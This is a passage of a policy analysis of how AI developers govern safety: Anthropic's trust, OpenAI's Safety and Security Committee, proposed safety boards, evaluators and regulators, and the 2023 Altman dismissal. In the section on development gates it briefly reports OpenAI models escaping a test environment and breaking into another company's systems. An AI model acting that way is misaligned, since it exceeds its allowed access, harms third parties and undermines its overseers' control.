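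This reasoning assumes that investors can tell when guardians are being foolish and when they are right. Suppose confidential tests suggest that a new model could help someone build a weapon, and the directors elected by the trust want a six-month delay. Investors see the lost revenue but not the evidence. They may think the directors are being unreasonable and vote to remove the trustees who appointed them. Even well-informed investors might object if most of the danger fell on people outside the company. An override therefore works well against foolish guardians, but poorly when the guardians are right about a danger that investors cannot see or would not bear themselves.

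Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the override makes guardians less able to pursue the mission and more likely to do too little. While the terms were secret, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* went further, arguing that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

Both the reassurance and the worry depend on how easily investors can use the override. Fried and Reiter were "confident" that it made a breakdown at Anthropic much less likely, though they added that the founders' shares could make it difficult or even impossible to use. They wrote before any threshold was public. The draft prospectus was later reported to set it at 85%, which is so high that trustees could upset most investors and keep their positions. Fried and Reiter also relied on a rule that certain board decisions needed either 61% of the directors or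 the consent of a director chosen by investors. The trust's four directors out of seven (57%) could not reach 61% alone. The rule had disappeared from the charter by October 2026, loops found.

Anthropic's trustees still have less freedom than OpenAI's guardians, but now mostly because of the founders' three board seats and the extra approval needed for one of the trust's four seats. These limits protect investors only when the founders or employees agree with the investors.

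The paper ends with a prediction that few other companies will adopt fully insulated guardians. In a shorter summary, Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians to add an override. Fried told Gioino that somebody might copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years, but that even then, seeking the trust's agreement can slow a company in a fast-moving business.

Early signs fit the prediction. Gioino reports that Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two senior figures who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, did not give those companies guardians. But founders who want to act without constraint would avoid guardians however well guardians had worked elsewhere, so the prediction could come true even if the theory behind it is wrong. Either way, Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on most companies to install guardians voluntarily, especially guardians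 whom investors cannot remove.

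## The view that safety needs its own body with power to stop a release

Every developer has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to release. Some writers would give that decision, or at least the job of advising on it, to a body responsible only for safety, so that its members would not have to weigh danger to the public against this year's revenue.

Supporters of a separate safety body argue that a board can mediate a dispute over computing time because the loser can hope to do better next year, but it cannot make things up to the victims of a model that helps somebody spread a disease. Most of those victims would never have dealt with the company. The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) gives them little protection because it sets no minimum level of safety, so a board could relax its tests slightly for each new model and defend each decision.

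The directors of a listed company may not misstate its accounts to raise the share price. Independent directors oversee the accounts, and an outside firm audits them. Supporters of a separate safety body want dangerous models treated similarly, though they disagree about how much power the body needs.

### Earlier ethics boards

Technology companies first tried bodies with less power. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI and closed it a week later, after employees petitioned against two of its eight members. In 2022 nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them first.

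Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examined which choices determine whether an ethics board reduces risk. Much depends on whether the board sits inside or outside the company. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and hear what is going on, but managers can disband the board, and its members may suffer for opposing a profitable launch. An external board can bind the company by contract and is harder to pressure, but it has to rely on public information and whatever the company shares, which may arrive late or in the middle of a very long document.

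Some seemingly minor procedural rules also matter. A board that needs nearly all its members present to vote will often fail to act, and one that meets only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues would let members choose their own successors and prevent anyone from removing a member over the substance of a decision. They also prefer funding that the company cannot use as leverage.

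Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, had several of these features. Meta paid for it through a trust funded several years ahead, and its annual budget was $20 million. In 2023 it was the only board in the study that could make binding decisions, but those decisions concerned content, not whether Meta could launch a product. A company that ignored a binding decision would mainly face a claim for breach of contract, which is a fairly weak sanction and would help little once a dangerous model was in circulation.

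### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety body closer to the centre of power. They point out that several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable AI, resigned in May 2024. They take these departures as a sign that nonprofit control of the company had not worked.

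They propose that states require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and other private companies. The committee would track the risks and benefits of AI with help from experts inside and outside the company. It would also recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits against them, and design a system for holding managers to them.

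The proposed safety body is modeled on the three committees that oversee audits, executive pay and the choice of directors at listed companies. Stock exchange rules require most of these committees, while the federal regulation that Fan and Nguyen cite mainly makes companies disclose which ones they have. Blair noted a link between independent audit committees and less accounting misconduct, which gives the comparison some support. But an audit committee can check a company's books against detailed accounting standards. Three safety experts would have no equally settled standard for a new AI model and would have to rely much more on their own judgment.

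The proposal is also milder than the worry behind it, because the committee only reviews and recommends. The full board decides, and investors usually have a lot of influence on the board of an ordinary start-up. Fan and Nguyen describe the result as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates on its website, although it represents the investors whom a committee might have to disappoint. They concede that the rule would cost young companies money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies the cost.

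Delaware law already lets a board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee. A legislature could go further and require the board to delegate decisions about releasing models.

### Two boards and a series of gates

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Carter (2026) proposes a new type of company under Delaware law, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". Carter argues that voluntary structures, including Anthropic's trust, cannot withstand the commercial pressure of AI development. The new company would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, each with clearly defined authority. Its safety obligations would come from statute, and its systems would have to pass checkpoints during development, known as development gates.

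The model is the German stock corporation, which has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, dismisses and oversees the managers. Nobody may sit on both. The supervisory board may not run the company, but certain transactions need its consent. If it refuses, the managers can put the question to the shareholders, who can overrule it with three-quarters of the votes cast. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board.

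A German supervisory board oversees the whole business, and its members don't have to be engineers. Carter's design shares its separation between the people who judge a system and the people who want to sell it. Separation alone doesn't guarantee much. Volkswagen had such a board throughout the years it sold cars with software that cheated emissions tests. A technical board might have been more likely to notice the cheating, but only if the engineers had shown it the software.

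A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A veto on releases doesn't address this danger, but gates could help. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI's employees had to make safety decisions at every step, such as how closely to supervise the models and how soon to resume testing after a partial fix. A committee that first sees a model shortly before launch would be too late to influence any of these decisions.

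### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has the only committee at a leading developer with a publicly documented power to stop a release. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Altman had left the committee by September. Fortune (2024) reported that its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and that the committee could now delay a launch until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

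The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, sets out the committee's current position. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not the commercial company. A contract between the two in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes, up to halting a model's release, even when the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds. This matters because the company could set those thresholds too loosely or fail to foresee a new kind of danger.

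The chair must sit on the foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security.

OpenAI also agreed to a rule that comes close to the pure form of this view. On safety and security issues, the directors of the commercial company may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule exempts these decisions from the balancing duty, so a director could not lawfully cite pleasing investors as a reason to release a risky model.

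The committee has a better sanction than Meta's Oversight Board had. If the company ignored the committee, the foundation could not only sue under the contract but also dismiss the company's directors. This depends on the foundation's board being willing to act, and in 2025 nearly all its members were also directors of the company. According to Fortune (2025), the committee had four members that November, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those three might approve a growth plan at one meeting and review the safety of the resulting model at another.

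In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

It is less clear whether the committee must approve each release or may only step in to stop one. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or somebody he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. If the committee's approval is required, a model cannot be released until the committee acts, but if the committee may only step in, the release goes ahead by default, and part-time members who miss a problem will have let the model through. Kolter has testified to reviews before release and to two formal requests for delay, which suggests something closer to required approval, at least for some models. But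 Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's consent.

The group also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. On paper the foundation can fix this, because the company must provide the staff, technology and other resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

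### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, KSL reported in October 2026. Both owe their seats to the trust rather than the founders, which makes them more independent of management than most directors. But nothing Anthropic has disclosed appears to let the committee stop a release if management or the full board objects.

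The two men's experience lies mostly outside AI. Narasimhan runs a drug company, which may be useful preparation, since drug companies cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves the trial evidence. Liddell has worked in corporate finance and at the White House. Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust is a body for good governance and not for AI safety applies to the committee too. Both men have to rely on employees to explain what the test results mean.

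Anthropic's board could give this committee a veto by resolution and take it back the same way. For the veto to last, it would have to be in the charter or in a contract with someone who could enforce it. A committee of two can also tie, so its founding documents would need to specify whether a tie blocks the release.

### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can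 redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power. A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, while an evaluator who finds a dangerous model can report it but cannot force anyone to act.

Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's Safety and Security Committee. They warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, so their account of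 the dismissals is not neutral. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, both the evaluators and the committee will hear less from employees.

Illinois's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If these audits work as financial audits do, each developer will hire and pay its own auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a large client. A yearly audit is also better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because a developer may release several models between audits.

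A public regulator is the remedy that Tallarita preferred for the most serious risks. Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, which the news outlet Transformer compared that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

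- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

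None of the three is law. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the idea of a separate body with power to stop a release, and it would apply the same rule to a company's competitors.

### How the designs compare

| Body | Who appoints it | Who can remove members | What it may see | Power | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, with members proposing candidates | Trustees, on members' recommendation | What Meta shares | Binding decisions on content | Meta, through a trust funded in advance |
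| Proposed safety committee for start-ups | Whoever elects the board | Whoever elects the board | Company information and expert advice | Advises the board | The company |
| German supervisory board | Shareholders, and staff at large companies | The groups that elected them | Managers' reports and company records | Consent to certain transactions | The company |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Its chair sees what the company's board sees | Can halt a release | The company must supply reasonable resources |
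| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's board | The board, or the trust by removing a director | What directors may see | No known veto | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator and the company, by agreement | No law makes the company keep them | Employee-like access at Anthropic, an agreed scope at OpenAI | Report | Left to each agreement |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | What the audit requires | Report | Probably the developer |
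| Proposed federal regulator | The government | The government | Evaluation results, and under one bill the company from inside | Could block a model | The government |

At present, the power to stop a release and the knowledge needed to judge it tend to belong to different people. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but its members work part-time and learn much of what they know from the company. METR's staff at Anthropic can see a great deal but have no power to stop a release. A company could combine the two by having embedded evaluators report directly to a committee with a veto, before a release and without management editing the report.

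### Capture and expertise

A safety body can become too close to the company it oversees. Its members may have friends and former employers in common with the company's managers, and attend meetings with them. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." According to Not For Private Gain, two directors who joined both boards in the past year, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent customers of OpenAI. Both directors have a say in who sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

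The usual remedy is to keep the membership separate, as OpenAI did with Kolter and Christiano, and to protect members from removal over their decisions. Fried and Reiter's objection to the insulated directors of Ben & Jerry's also applies to this arrangement, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a powerful ethics board would itself need oversight. A narrow mandate reduces the problem if "safety" is defined, because a committee that can rule only on the safety of models has less room to take up an unrelated cause than a board with authority over a whole brand.

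Independent experts are also hard to find, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He is still an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but because of his new role on the committee, he now stays out of all the center's model evaluations and anything else that concerns OpenAI, so the government has lost some of his help.

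Christiano has remained critical despite his past employment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. One or two expert members can explain the evidence to the rest, but they can't check every test themselves, so a committee of experts still needs staff.

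### Diluted responsibility

Making one body responsible for safety may lead others in the company to worry less about it. Schuett and colleagues see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence, but warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on it.

If a company's own testers catch 90% of dangerous flaws and a committee catches half of the rest, the share that gets through falls from 10% to 5%. But if the testers relax because the committee exists and catch only 80%, 10% still get through, the same as with no committee. If they relax further, more flaws get through than with no committee. The committee helps even less if it depends on the testers' reports, since it will then tend to miss the same flaws.

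A company can limit this effect by making clear who is responsible for what. The testers and the chief executive should have to state that they consider a model safe before the committee reviews it, so they cannot treat its approval as a substitute for their own work. The rest of the board cannot leave safety entirely to the committee either, because the board sets the budget and timetable. A committee that can only refuse a finished model has little influence over whether the company hired enough testers a year earlier.

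### Deadlock and too much caution

A veto seldom produces deadlock in the strict sense, because if the committee refuses, the model stays unreleased. The risk is that the committee will refuse too often, because people will blame its members for an accident but rarely for a medical discovery delayed by six months. Weiss had the same worry about zealous guardians.

OpenAI's rule allows for this better than a simple duty to prevent harm would. The mission is to benefit humanity, so the committee can count the good a model would do its users and has to leave out only the shareholders' gains. A charter could also make each hold expire after a few months unless the committee renewed it with written reasons. Or it could copy the German rule and let a very large majority of shareholders overrule a refusal, but this would give a say to the investors the committee was meant to keep out of the decision.

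Critics can also point to 2023, when, according to an account reported by Fortune, Altman kept his job while the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about safety left. But those directors had taken the most drastic step available to them, dismissing the chief executive. Employees who would threaten to leave over a dismissal might well accept a two-month delay to one model. A committee that can order such a delay gives the board an option between staying silent and dismissing the chief executive.

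## Can a board balance the interests of people outside the company?

If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have worked for the developer, lent it money or bought its products. They could not escape the danger by dealing with a different company. A mediating board settles disputes among people who contribute to a company and can stop contributing, so it is not obvious what it could do for anyone else.

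### Whom the theory counts as a team member

Blair and Stout equate a company's interests with the joint welfare of everyone who makes a firm-specific investment in it and agrees to let its board settle their disputes. Besides investors and employees, this group can include a town that builds roads for an AI developer's data centre. It cannot include a city on another continent that suffers an epidemic, because that city has neither invested in the company nor accepted its board as a mediator.

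Blair and Stout do mention the wider public in their evidence of how directors used to see their job. In 1946 Frank Abrams, the chairman of Standard Oil of New Jersey, described the job as balancing the claims of stockholders, employees, customers and "the public at large". But Blair and Stout's own test excludes most of that public, and so does their account of why directors behave well. In that account, directors try to meet the minimum demands of each important group because the company might fall apart if the group left, a threat that potential victims of an epidemic cannot make.

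Millions of people made the text and pictures that AI models learn from, so the public has arguably invested in AI. That contribution might justify giving those people a share of the profits, but it is a poor basis for protecting people from harm, because a child who had never written anything would be just as vulnerable.

### What the PBC form adds

Under the Delaware Code, the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) covers a wider group, "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". These people can live anywhere and need not have contributed anything to the company. The definition of a public benefit includes reducing a negative effect on any category of people, which is broad enough to cover safety. The law therefore lets the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI take potential victims into account, even though these people are not on Blair and Stout's team.

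It gives them little beyond that. Under the statute, directors with no conflict of interest do not breach their duty of loyalty by failing to balance competing interests, unless the charter says otherwise. Owning shares does not create a conflict merely because a decision sets shareholders against the public, so a director whose shares would gain millions from a release can still count as disinterested.

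*Drakes Landing* confirmed how much freedom directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have in balancing interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect informed and disinterested PBC boards to have "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, which relies on directors having this freedom. A board could equally use that freedom to give the interests of people outside the company very little weight.

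Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus counts harm to outsiders only where it might become a cost to the company. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement", drawing on a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with Oxfam. The register's cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content.

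Those cases involved other organisations' systems, and past harm is a weak guide to a disaster that has never happened. But a public statement would at least let outsiders see and dispute what the directors assumed about them.

### Who speaks for outsiders

Fried and Reiter trace the use of mission guardians to three beliefs: that a company should partly serve society, that directors chosen by investors will not do this reliably, and that guardians who answer to nobody can represent society effectively. The third belief is the hardest to defend.

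Voters can remove a member of parliament, and a court can replace a guardian who neglects a child. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, choose their own successors, and only the company and its larger shareholders are known to have the power to enforce the trust agreement. Nobody in Kenya or Brazil had a say in who the trustees are, though an epidemic started with the help of AI could easily reach both countries.

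The trustees may still protect the public well. Trustees who choose one another can look for expertise, and they do not have to please voters. Blair and Stout give another reason to value this independence, since they expect directors elected by particular groups to defend their constituents like legislators rather than act as disinterested trustees. But the independence that helps trustees mediate also makes them poor representatives. If Anthropic's trustees decide that the public would accept a certain risk, they are relying on their own judgment, and the public cannot correct them.

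An elected official has a better claim to speak for outsiders. Delaware's elected attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But this notice doesn't cover new models, and Delaware's voters are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

### Board seats for workers and the environment

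*An Organizational Theory of Corporate Law* (Aguirre, Yen and Battilana, 2025) proposes putting representatives of workers and the environment on company boards. As in Blair and Stout's work, the argument is that shareholders are not the only investors. Workers supply labour and the environment supplies natural resources, and every company needs both. Aguirre and colleagues leave out customers, suppliers, creditors, governments and local communities because they think that contributing to a company or being affected by it is not enough, a test that would also exclude the victims of an epidemic.

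The proposal is still useful here, because the environment has the same difficulty as the public: it cannot bargain with a company or leave it. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that government agencies, charities and professional bodies should together choose its representatives, who would serve limited terms and hold enough seats to matter. They describe several precedents:

- Faith in Nature, a British beauty company, gave a board seat and a vote to an environmental expert acting as nature's guardian. It keeps the guardian's pay separate from other directors' and publishes decisions that go against the guardian's advice. At least five other organisations have since appointed nature to their boards.
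- New Zealand made a mountain a legal person and created a body to be its "face and voice". Half of the eight members come from a local tribe, and the conservation minister appoints the other half.
- The oil company ConocoPhillips had a Harvard professor of environmental law on its board for eleven years, at $350,000 a year. The professor resigned under public pressure after the company went ahead with a controversial drilling project in Alaska.

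An AI company could adapt this method by letting public health agencies and scientific academies choose directors to represent the public. The ConocoPhillips case suggests that one sympathetic expert without special protection would change little. Publishing the advice a board rejected would help, but the company would sometimes have to withhold the reasons because they could show readers how to misuse the model.

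Blair and Stout would expect directors who represent particular stakeholders to increase conflict in the boardroom. Aguirre and colleagues answer with a review of research on worker representation in Europe, which found no harm to companies' finances and some modest gains in productivity. This is reassuring about workers, who want their employer to survive, but less informative about a delegate for the public, who might not care whether the company does. Worker representatives would not be a substitute for a public delegate either, because AI employees who own shares stand to gain from a release.

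Aguirre and colleagues also propose a "duty of deliberation". Directors would have to explain how they had considered each group, for instance with a simple cost-benefit analysis and a comparison of alternatives. Aguirre and colleagues accept that some directors might decide first and find reasons afterwards, but argue that even these directors would have to think about the effects. If the duty also covered the public, an AI company's board would have to write down how likely it thought a disaster was.

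### A release decision in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A company with $200 billion in assets can earn $10 billion by releasing a model, but the release carries some chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, nearly all of it to outsiders. Its directors give a dollar of harm to outsiders the same weight as a dollar of earnings and, for simplicity, ignore any other benefit to users.

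| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected loss | Result of balancing | Best for the company alone | Under a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion | $0.02 billion | Release | Release | Allowed |
| 1 in 500 | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | Release | Release | Forbidden |
| 1 in 50 | $20 billion | $4 billion | Do not release | Release | Forbidden |
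| 1 in 10 | $100 billion | $20 billion | Do not release | Do not release | Forbidden |

If the board balances expected benefits against expected harms, it should release the model when the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100 and withhold it when the chance is higher. The board therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of that chance, but it has no good way to check the estimates it receives. Suppose one team of experts estimates 1 in 10,000 and another estimates 1 in 50. Directors who trusted both teams equally would expect $10.05 billion of harm, almost exactly what the company would earn. If they trusted the first team slightly more, they would release the model.

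A good safety record would not prove that a board can balance the interests of people outside the company. If every release carried a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, a company would still have about a two in three chance of making twenty releases without a disaster. Each new model may also be dangerous in ways that earlier models were not.

The decision also depends on how much weight the directors give to harm to outsiders. If they counted it at a tenth of its value, the $20 billion in the third row would shrink to $2 billion and they would release the model.

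The company can lose only the $200 billion it owns, and limited liability prevents victims from collecting the other $800 billion from its shareholders. Release is therefore profitable for the company until the chance of disaster reaches 1 in 20. Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 20, release benefits the company but does more expected harm than good.

Shareholders of a company close to insolvency have a similar reason to gamble at other people's expense. In a 1991 case that Blair and Stout discuss, a Delaware court upheld a board's refusal to take such a gamble, referring to the directors' obligation to "the community of interest that sustained the corporation". If the possible disaster is large enough, shareholders of a healthy company have the same reason to gamble, and most of the people harmed would be outside that community.

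The cap matters less for a very valuable company. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at its flotation price, so its shareholders could lose more than $1 trillion if a court held the company responsible for a disaster. They would still have too little reason to be cautious about disasters that did more damage than the company was worth, or about harm that nobody could trace to its models.

### Safety as a fixed limit

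If the company has set a fixed limit, such as a promise not to release any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, higher earnings cannot justify more risk. Under balancing, a model that earned $100 billion instead of $10 billion would be acceptable at any risk below 1 in 10.

The directors still have to estimate the probability, unless the limit refers to something testers can observe. For example, a company could refuse to release any model that helped untrained people carry out the main steps in making a dangerous virus. This rule is easier to check, but it misses dangers that nobody thought to test for.

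Limits have other drawbacks. In the second row of the table, the company would give up $10 billion to avoid $2 billion of expected harm. A limit on each release also lets the total risk build up. A hundred releases at exactly 1 in 1,000 would carry nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster. And a company that holds back may lose the market to a rival with no such limit. For this reason, Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at only one or two companies are unlikely to do society much good. A board that balances could treat the rival's plans as a reason to release its own model, since the danger would come anyway, but if every board reasoned this way, none would hold back.

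On safety issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. The agreement with the California Attorney General bars them from considering "any other interest", which excludes shareholders' interests and the separate claims of employees and suppliers that a mediating board would weigh. Not For Private Gain considers this rule the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. But the rule sets no fixed limit, and a mission of benefiting humanity still requires directors to compare a model's benefits with its dangers, using the same uncertain probabilities.

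Supporters of a mediating board can reply that the board should treat safety as a limit and mediate only within it. Blair and Stout's theory allows this, because they accept that contracts and outside laws, such as those on minimum wages and discrimination, restrict what a board may do to its team. A safety law, or a separate body with a veto, could restrict the board in the same way. If the limit delayed a model, the board would still have to decide whether to cut other projects, renegotiate with suppliers or pay smaller bonuses.

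This is still the same theory if somebody outside the board sets and enforces the limit, but not if the board has to do so itself. Suppose the investors, suppliers, founders and employees all want to release a model that exceeds the limit. The board then has no dispute to mediate, and refusing might drive some of them away. A board that refused anyway would be acting as a mission guardian. Blair and Stout's theory gives the board a reason to refuse only if some contributors, such as researchers who joined for the safety work, threaten to leave over the release. The public's protection would then depend on how many of those researchers the company still employed and how badly it needed them.

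## Who prevailed when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

Employees who can leave together may push a board towards safety, but they can also undo a decision that the board had the legal right to make. OpenAI's employees undid such a decision in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday, after nearly all the company's employees had threatened to leave.

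### A nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. They soon concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned. Fried and Reiter recount that in 2019 the board moved the business and its employees into a new for-profit company, which raised $1 billion from Microsoft. That year the nonprofit also dropped the words about financial return from its mission. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the company. The nonprofit, employees and other investors held the rest through a holding company.

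According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than investors.

The nonprofit's directors had full control of the company. OpenAI warned investors in writing that they could lose their entire investment, and that its duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The independent directors owned no shares. No investor, supplier or employee could therefore formally overrule the board, although the company could not operate without Microsoft's servers or its own researchers.

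By November 2023 several directors had left, leaving six. Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he agreed that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

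### Five days in November

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the decision on Thursday 16 November, The Verge (2026) reported. Around noon on Friday they told Altman of it in a video call. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company, and he resigned that day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal moments before the public did. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement contained no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Three more people left on Friday, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

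On Saturday Microsoft, which had publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI, was privately pressing for Altman's return, as were the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors. Many employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they were waiting to sell some of their shares. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's shares at zero. Thrive completed a purchase of employees' shares three months later. Shares worth $100,000 a year earlier would have sold for about $276,000 in that deal, if the company had issued no new shares in between.

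Senior managers told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the directors' duty could not be to let the company die. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think it was true in this case.

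That weekend the directors also talked with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea but remembered his colleagues as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was pushing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. The directors told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and assured all OpenAI employees that they could have jobs too.

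By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati, the board's first choice to replace Altman, signed it. So did Sutskever, the director who had assembled the written case against Altman, and he said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Fried and Reiter date the announcement to the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024. The outgoing directors had kept their legal powers. Altman clarified at a trial in 2026, California Insider reported, that they themselves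 had rehired him and appointed the new board.

### What the law firm found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, they concluded that Altman and the old board had lost trust in each other, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers.

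WilmerHale's lawyers criticised the directors for moving quickly, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the public statement of 17 November accurately described the board's reasons, so the review did not clear Altman of the charge that he had been less than candid.

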